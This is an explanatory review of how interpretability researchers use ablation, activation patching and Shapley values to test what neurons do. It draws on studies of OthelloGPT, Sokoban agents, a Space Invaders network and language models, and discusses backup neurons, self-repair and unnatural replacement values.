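In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces along a row, column or diagonal, so the same square can be legal for different reasons. Singh and colleagues looked for neurons in OthelloGPT that respond to one such line. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron's activity over 6,000 games, which gave a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

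For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, the researchers chose two lines that could make the square legal and selected the neurons whose rules matched one of the lines. They set these neurons to zero in positions from 500 test games. In some positions only the matching line made the square legal, and in others only the other line did. If the neurons do what their rules describe, setting them to zero should mainly have an effect in the first kind of position.

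| Effect of zeroing the neurons | Matching line | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the square's score | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average fall in its probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

The neurons matter more for the line that their rules describe, by about twofold when measured by the average fall in score or probability and about fourfold in the most extreme cases. After finding weak results for the 12 squares around the centre, the researchers also calculated the figures without them, and the advantage in the most extreme cases rose to tenfold. Their reason for the exclusion, that neurons near the centre share more of the work, is plausible. But they excluded these squares after looking at the results, so the figures for all 60 squares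 are more reliable.

The ablation only reduced the network's accuracy at picking legal moves from almost 100 to 99.4 per cent. This measure counts an error only if an illegal move scores higher than a legal one. In one position, the score of a legal square dropped from 8.6 to 4.0, but the illegal squares scored around 2.2, so the network still counted as correct.

Singh and colleagues also replaced neurons' activations with the values their decision trees predicted. The network kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the same neurons or replacing their activations with averages caused a sharp drop, especially in layers 5 and 6. This is a good way to test a description of a neuron because it keeps only the activity that the description captures.

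### Sokoban

Several groups have intervened on agents that play Sokoban, and the agents all have a similar design. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that covers the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its activity over to the next move.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which used probes to find the agent's planned route, also has a control with random vectors. The researchers drew 25 levels of each of two types and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it. Each level has a short and a long solution, and the researchers tried to make the agent take the long one. Adding the probes' vectors to the third layer redirected the agent's own route in 98.8 per cent of levels and a box's route in 80.6 per cent. Random vectors of similar length redirected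 the agent's route in 27.8 per cent and the box's in 4.1 per cent.

The 27.8 per cent is an average over five sets of random vectors, whose results varied widely. Part of the intervention acts on the squares of the short route, so even a random disturbance there may leave the long route as the only good option. Without the random control, the whole 98.8 per cent would have looked like an effect of the probes' directions.

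Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels and measured how often an intervention changed the move as intended. Interventions using a probe for the direction in which boxes would move succeeded in 49.3 per cent of cases. Those using a probe for the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1 per cent, although that probe predicted fairly well, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

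A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) inspected all 96 channels by eye instead of using probes. They labelled 59 of them "path channels" because they are active on squares where the agent or a box will later move in a certain direction. Other channels represent the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 had no clear meaning.

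They edited the channels in 10,000 moves to make the agent go in a different direction. The table compares their success rates with the best-case results of the earlier probes, which count a success if any of the three other directions works:

| What the researchers edited | Moves redirected |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
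| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The researchers conclude that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The figures support this much better for the agent's movements than for the boxes, where the channels did only slightly better than the probe. The highest scores, from the next-move channels, are the least surprising because those channels come just before the final layers that choose the action. Editing them is almost the same as editing the action, so showing that they cause the move doesn't explain why the agent chose it.

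To test which channels store the plan, the researchers set a channel's carried-over activity to zero before each step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. This removes what the channel has stored but not what the network can work out immediately. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

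The 37 less important channels include the next-move channels that controlled nearly every move when the researchers edited them directly. The same channels can have almost no effect under one intervention yet determine the move under another because the network recalculates the next move at every step and has little need to store it between steps.

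## How ablation can miss or exaggerate a neuron's role

An ablation may have no effect because the network has another way to produce the same behaviour. It may also have a large effect because the replacement value disrupts later neurons that were working normally.

### Two neurons that back each other up

Suppose neurons F and G both have an activation of 1, and either one is enough to make an agent go left. There are two ways to build such an agent. The first works like the earlier Blackjack example with two sufficient neurons: F and G are in the last hidden layer, each adds 1.0 to Left's lead over Right, and everything else subtracts 0.6. In the second, F and G are in an earlier layer and feed two later neurons that compute

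relu(F + G) − relu(F + G − 1)

This equals 1 if F, G or both are active. The later neurons add 2.0 times this value to Left's lead, and everything else again subtracts 0.6.

| Agent | Left's lead | F removed | F and G removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G in the last layer | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| F and G in an earlier layer | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

In both agents, ablating either neuron alone leaves the choice unchanged, and ablating both flips it. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time and counts changed actions would conclude that neither matters. Measuring the lead corrects this mistake in the first agent, where each ablation reduces it by 1.0. In the second agent, the lead doesn't change until both neurons are ablated.

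Brains have similar backups. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion experiments on animals, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying one impairs these movements only temporarily, while destroying both causes a lasting deficit.

### Testing pairs and larger groups

Ablating neurons in pairs can reveal a backup. Write drop(F) for the fall in the lead when F is removed. Then

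interaction = drop(F and G) − drop(F) − drop(G)

The interaction is 0 in the first agent and 2.0 in the second. If an agent needed both neurons, removing either would reduce the lead by the full 2.0, and the interaction would be −2.0. Counting changed choices is less reliable. It gives the first agent an interaction of 1, although the two effects on the lead add up, because the lead falls below zero only when both neurons are ablated.

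Even ablating all 2,016 pairs in a layer of 64 neurons can miss a backup. If any one of three neurons is enough to produce an action, removing two of them won't change the action.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reduces the number of tests by first removing one set of components that seem important, then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining component has grown. In the second agent, removing F raises the effect of ablating G from 0 to 2.0. The method recovered the known backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must supply the right name. The paper also shows that ablating components one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

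Shapley values, which come from game theory, take account of groups of every size. Imagine switching on a network's neurons one by one in a random order and recording how much each one improves performance. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of neurons, and S runs over all groups that leave out neuron i. V(S) is the performance when only the neurons in S are working, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of these groups that are the same size as S. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) shows that a neuron that never adds anything gets a value of zero, and that interchangeable neurons get equal values. The values add up to the difference in performance between the full network and one with every neuron off.

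If performance is measured as Left's lead, F and G each get a value of 1.0 in both agents. Neither neuron looks irrelevant any more, but the values no longer show whether their effects add up or they back each other up. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares neurons that back each other up to the string players in an orchestra. The others can cover for one missing player, so each player has a small value, but the section as a whole has a large one.

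*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) calculates a separate Shapley value for each neuron and each number in the network's output. For an agent, this would give each neuron one value per action score.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every possible group of neurons, which means 524,288 groups for 19 neurons and about 18 quintillion for 64. Researchers therefore sample random orderings of the neurons. With 1,000 orderings, a layer of 64 neurons still needs about 64,000 altered networks, each run on all the test states.

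### A Space Invaders agent

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compares single ablations with Shapley values in a 19-neuron network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network's connections and weights. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

The two methods disagreed most about node 0, the output for doing nothing:

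| What the researchers removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Node 0 with all 11 of its connections | almost none |
| Node 0's connection to itself | the largest drop from cutting any one connection |
| The connection from input −4 to node 0 | almost none |
| Both of these connections | the score recovered |

Input −4 excites node 0, and the node's connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting the self-connection makes node 0 win too often, and the agent stops acting. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well removes the excitation and reverses the damage. Neuroscientists have seen the same effect in cats and people, and call it the Sprague effect.

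Node 0 had the highest Shapley value, although removing it alone did almost no harm. The mechanism explains the results for the two connections, but it is less clear why the whole node ranks first. In a random order, half of the other nodes are missing on average when a node's effect is measured. A node can therefore matter a great deal in these damaged networks but very little in the intact network that plays the game.

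### Activations that never occur in play

Suppose neuron H, in an earlier layer, has an activation between 4 and 6 in every state the agent meets. Its only connection is to a later neuron K, which computes relu(3 − H). K therefore outputs 0 in all of these states, and H has no effect on the agent's choice. But zeroing H raises K to 3. If K has a contrast of −2 and Left was ahead by 1.0, Left is now behind by 5.0 and the agent goes right. Zero ablation thus makes H look decisive, even though replacing its activation with any value it takes in play would leave the choice unchanged.

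Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant a* that does the least damage:

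a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. E averages over the inputs for one task. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a*, because a random replacement does at least as much damage on average as the best single value it might draw. Li and Janson found a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

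Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small's attention heads and neuron layers, using a task in which the model must supply the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from the usual methods came from the inserted values. The ranking of components also changed with the method. They compared each method's ranking with the one produced by taking the replacement from a similar sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, but only 0.590 for zero ablation.

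Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of backups. Removing F from the second agent does no damage, so optimal ablation, which uses the least damaging replacement value, can't show any either.

A simpler option is to replace the neuron's activation with its most common value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tried this on randomly chosen halves of the attention neurons in four models. Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60 per cent to 51 with the most common value, 50 with the mean and 48 with zero. Using activations from random or generated text reduced accuracy to between 18 and 27 per cent. In an image classifier, the first three methods worked about equally well, so the best choice depends on the model.

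### Self-repair in language models

A network can also offset part of an ablation's effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. They compared the direct effect this removed from the correct token's score with the total change in that score. If a head was directly adding 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowered the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network had made up the other 0.3.

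They found self-repair in several families of models, mainly in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They identified two causes of self-repair.

The first cause of self-repair is normalisation. Suppose a network divides its last layer by its root mean square, and two neurons with activations of 4 and 3 each have a contrast of 0.5. The lead is 3.5 before the division and 0.99 after it. Zeroing the first neuron reduces the undivided lead to 1.5. With the old divisor, the final lead would be 0.42, but the divisor also falls, so the final lead is 0.71. The final lead therefore falls by only half as much as expected, even though no other neuron has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair in their models.

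They call the second cause erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often did much of the subtracting, but which neurons did so varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

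Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. They also warned that some of it may be a side effect of activations that never occur when the model is used normally.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They also test whether neurons with suggestive output weights cause a model's answer.

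Four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They measured the margin between the average logit of the words for the right verdict and the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

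The researchers used only the weights to select "directions", which are neurons or similar units with a fixed output vector. A direction qualified if the words it most strongly promotes or suppresses include one related to truth or falsity, such as "true", "wrong" or "illusion". In Qwen alone, 6,310 directions qualified, so the researchers tested only some of them. They had already noticed the most important neurons from their activity, and this search found them again.

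A direction's contribution E was how far the margin fell when its activation was replaced with the one it has on the partner statement. A positive E means the direction supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means the direction opposes it.

One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models stood out, and Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Swapping their activations with those from the partner statement reduced the combined margin on true and false statements by 52.7 to 56.6 per cent. These percentages make the core look more dominant than it is, because a swap inserts evidence for the wrong verdict as well as removing evidence for the right one. Swapping a neuron that alone determined the verdict would completely reverse the margin, which is a reduction of 200 per cent. If the effect is roughly linear, removing the core's information without inserting the opposite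 would reduce the margin by only about half as much as the swap did, or 26 to 28 per cent. After the swap, the models still favoured the correct verdict on average.

Of the 97 other directions tested, some contributed a little to the verdict, but many did nothing or opposed it. A Gemma neuron that strongly promotes "wrong" lowered the margin by 1.4 on true statements and by 0.7 on false ones. A Llama neuron that suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying" lowered the two margins, which total 7.8, by 0.04 and 0.06. Searching for strong connections to truth words found the main causes, but also many neurons that had little effect or the opposite effect.

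### The signed dose

Ahmad and colleagues then changed the core's activation gradually and measured how the other directions responded. They put every possible activation v on a single scale, which they call the dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a(x′) − a(x))

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on the current input, a(x′) is its activation on the partner input, and m is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 keeps the normal activation, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the partner's activation.

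Two studies that both "remove" the same neuron can change its activation by very different amounts. Suppose neuron C from the four-neuron agent has an activation of 5 in the present state and 1 in the partner state. Replacing its activation with its average of 4 is a dose of 0.5, and patching is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −1.5, which puts the activation below its natural value in either state.

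Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions of the other directions changed roughly in a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the direction's contribution when the core is at its midpoint. The slope γ measures how much the contribution changes with the core. A direction with a positive γ is a "relay", which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative γ is a "counterweight", which opposes it.

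One Qwen neuron has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. According to the formula, it contributes −2.95 in the normal model and −0.63 after a full swap of the core. The measured values were about −2.87 and −0.51. The neuron opposes the correct verdict in both cases, but its opposition is more than two logits weaker after the swap. A researcher running an ablation study would record this change as compensation for the damage to the core.

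Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues describe these 68 as following an "affine law", but the test was only for a slope, not for a straight line. Straight lines fitted to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements or fitting a slight curve predicted these values better. The response levelled off beyond a full swap.

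### One cause of self-repair or several

Ahmad and colleagues attribute self-repair to opposition that is already present in the intact model and weakens when the core's signal weakens, so no component has to switch on after the damage. Rushing and Nanda's erasure neurons fit this account well.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate of up to 30 per cent, because the two studies made different changes. Replacing a neuron's value with another natural one need not shrink the model's activations, while zeroing or resampling an attention head often does.

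They also tested GPT-2 Small on the task of supplying a name, with two attention heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the formula. All seven were counterweights, including five that earlier researchers had labelled as backups. The strongest counterweight by far was a head already known to suppress the token the model is about to predict.

A negative slope isn't enough to establish opposition, however. In the second agent above, lowering F gradually from 1 to 0 raises G's contribution linearly from 0 to 2.0. G would count as a counterweight by its slope, but it is only a backup, because it doesn't oppose anything while F is normal. Similarly, one of the counterweights in Mistral supports the correct verdict by about 0.22 when the core is normal. Establishing opposition therefore also requires checking the contribution at a dose of 1.

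Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out backups that become active only after an ablation. Opposition already present in the network is a well-supported cause of self-repair, but it may not be the only one.

### What the weights did predict

The weights did predict how strongly a direction depended on the core. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the core's output vector and each direction's input weights, which equals the virtual weight divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. They converted each similarity to a z-score by comparing it with the similarities for 2,000 units drawn at random from the direction's layer. The rank correlation between this score and the size of γ was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen.

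The score doesn't predict the sign of γ, so it can't distinguish relays from counterweights. It also tracked the size of a direction's effect in the normal model about as closely as it tracked γ. A high score is uninformative if the core can't affect the neuron. One Qwen neuron scored 14.1, among the highest in the study, although neither core neuron can affect a neuron in its position.

### Whether a neuron matters and what it does

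Even an ablation without these problems can show that a neuron affects the behaviour without showing what the neuron does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the job it does in the computation.

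Temporarily silencing one area of the brain in a zebra finch, a songbird, disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The area is therefore not essential for producing the song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that normally receive the area's signals.

The area's importance also changes with age. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* reports that the disruption lasts for hours to days in adult birds. *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* describes a more serious effect in young birds, which lose the structure their songs have begun to develop. A trained network with fixed weights can't recover over several days as a bird can, but a sudden ablation can disrupt its later layers in the same way.

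Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped particular games from starting. Each of these transistors performs a simple operation that the affected game needs, and none is dedicated to a game.

Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating what it supposedly does and predicting which quantities an intervention should and shouldn't change. Zeroing C makes the four-neuron agent go right, but that would happen whether C detects a wall on the right, detects a coin on the left, or has the same activation in every state. Patching in C's activation from a state with the coin but no wall would help distinguish these explanations. The activation should fall if C detects the wall, and stay the same if C detects the coin or is constant. Removing the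 coin would then distinguish the last two.

Comparing several interventions can also show how components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced the area in both halves, activity didn't recover before the delay ended. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

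### Which problems affect the last hidden layer

Several of these problems can't occur in the last hidden layer of a plain network, because only multiplication and addition come after it:

| Problem | Last hidden layer | Earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Backup neurons | can hide an effect on the choice, but not on the margin | can hide both |
| Unnatural activations | change the margin by a known amount | can also disrupt later neurons |
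| Compensation by later neurons | impossible | possible |
| Compensation by normalisation | only if the network normalises this layer | only if a later step normalises |
| Unknown role | effect on each score known, but not what the neuron detects | both may be unknown |

In a plain last layer, a neuron's Shapley value for the margin, measured against zero, is its contrast times its activation, so it can be computed without sampling. The constant replacement that minimises the average squared error in the action scores is the neuron's mean activation, so optimal ablation by that measure is the same as mean ablation.

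These simplifications apply to a single decision. Over a whole game, a changed action also changes the states that follow. The Sokoban agents also carry activity over from one step to the next, so an ablation can affect later decisions through that activity.
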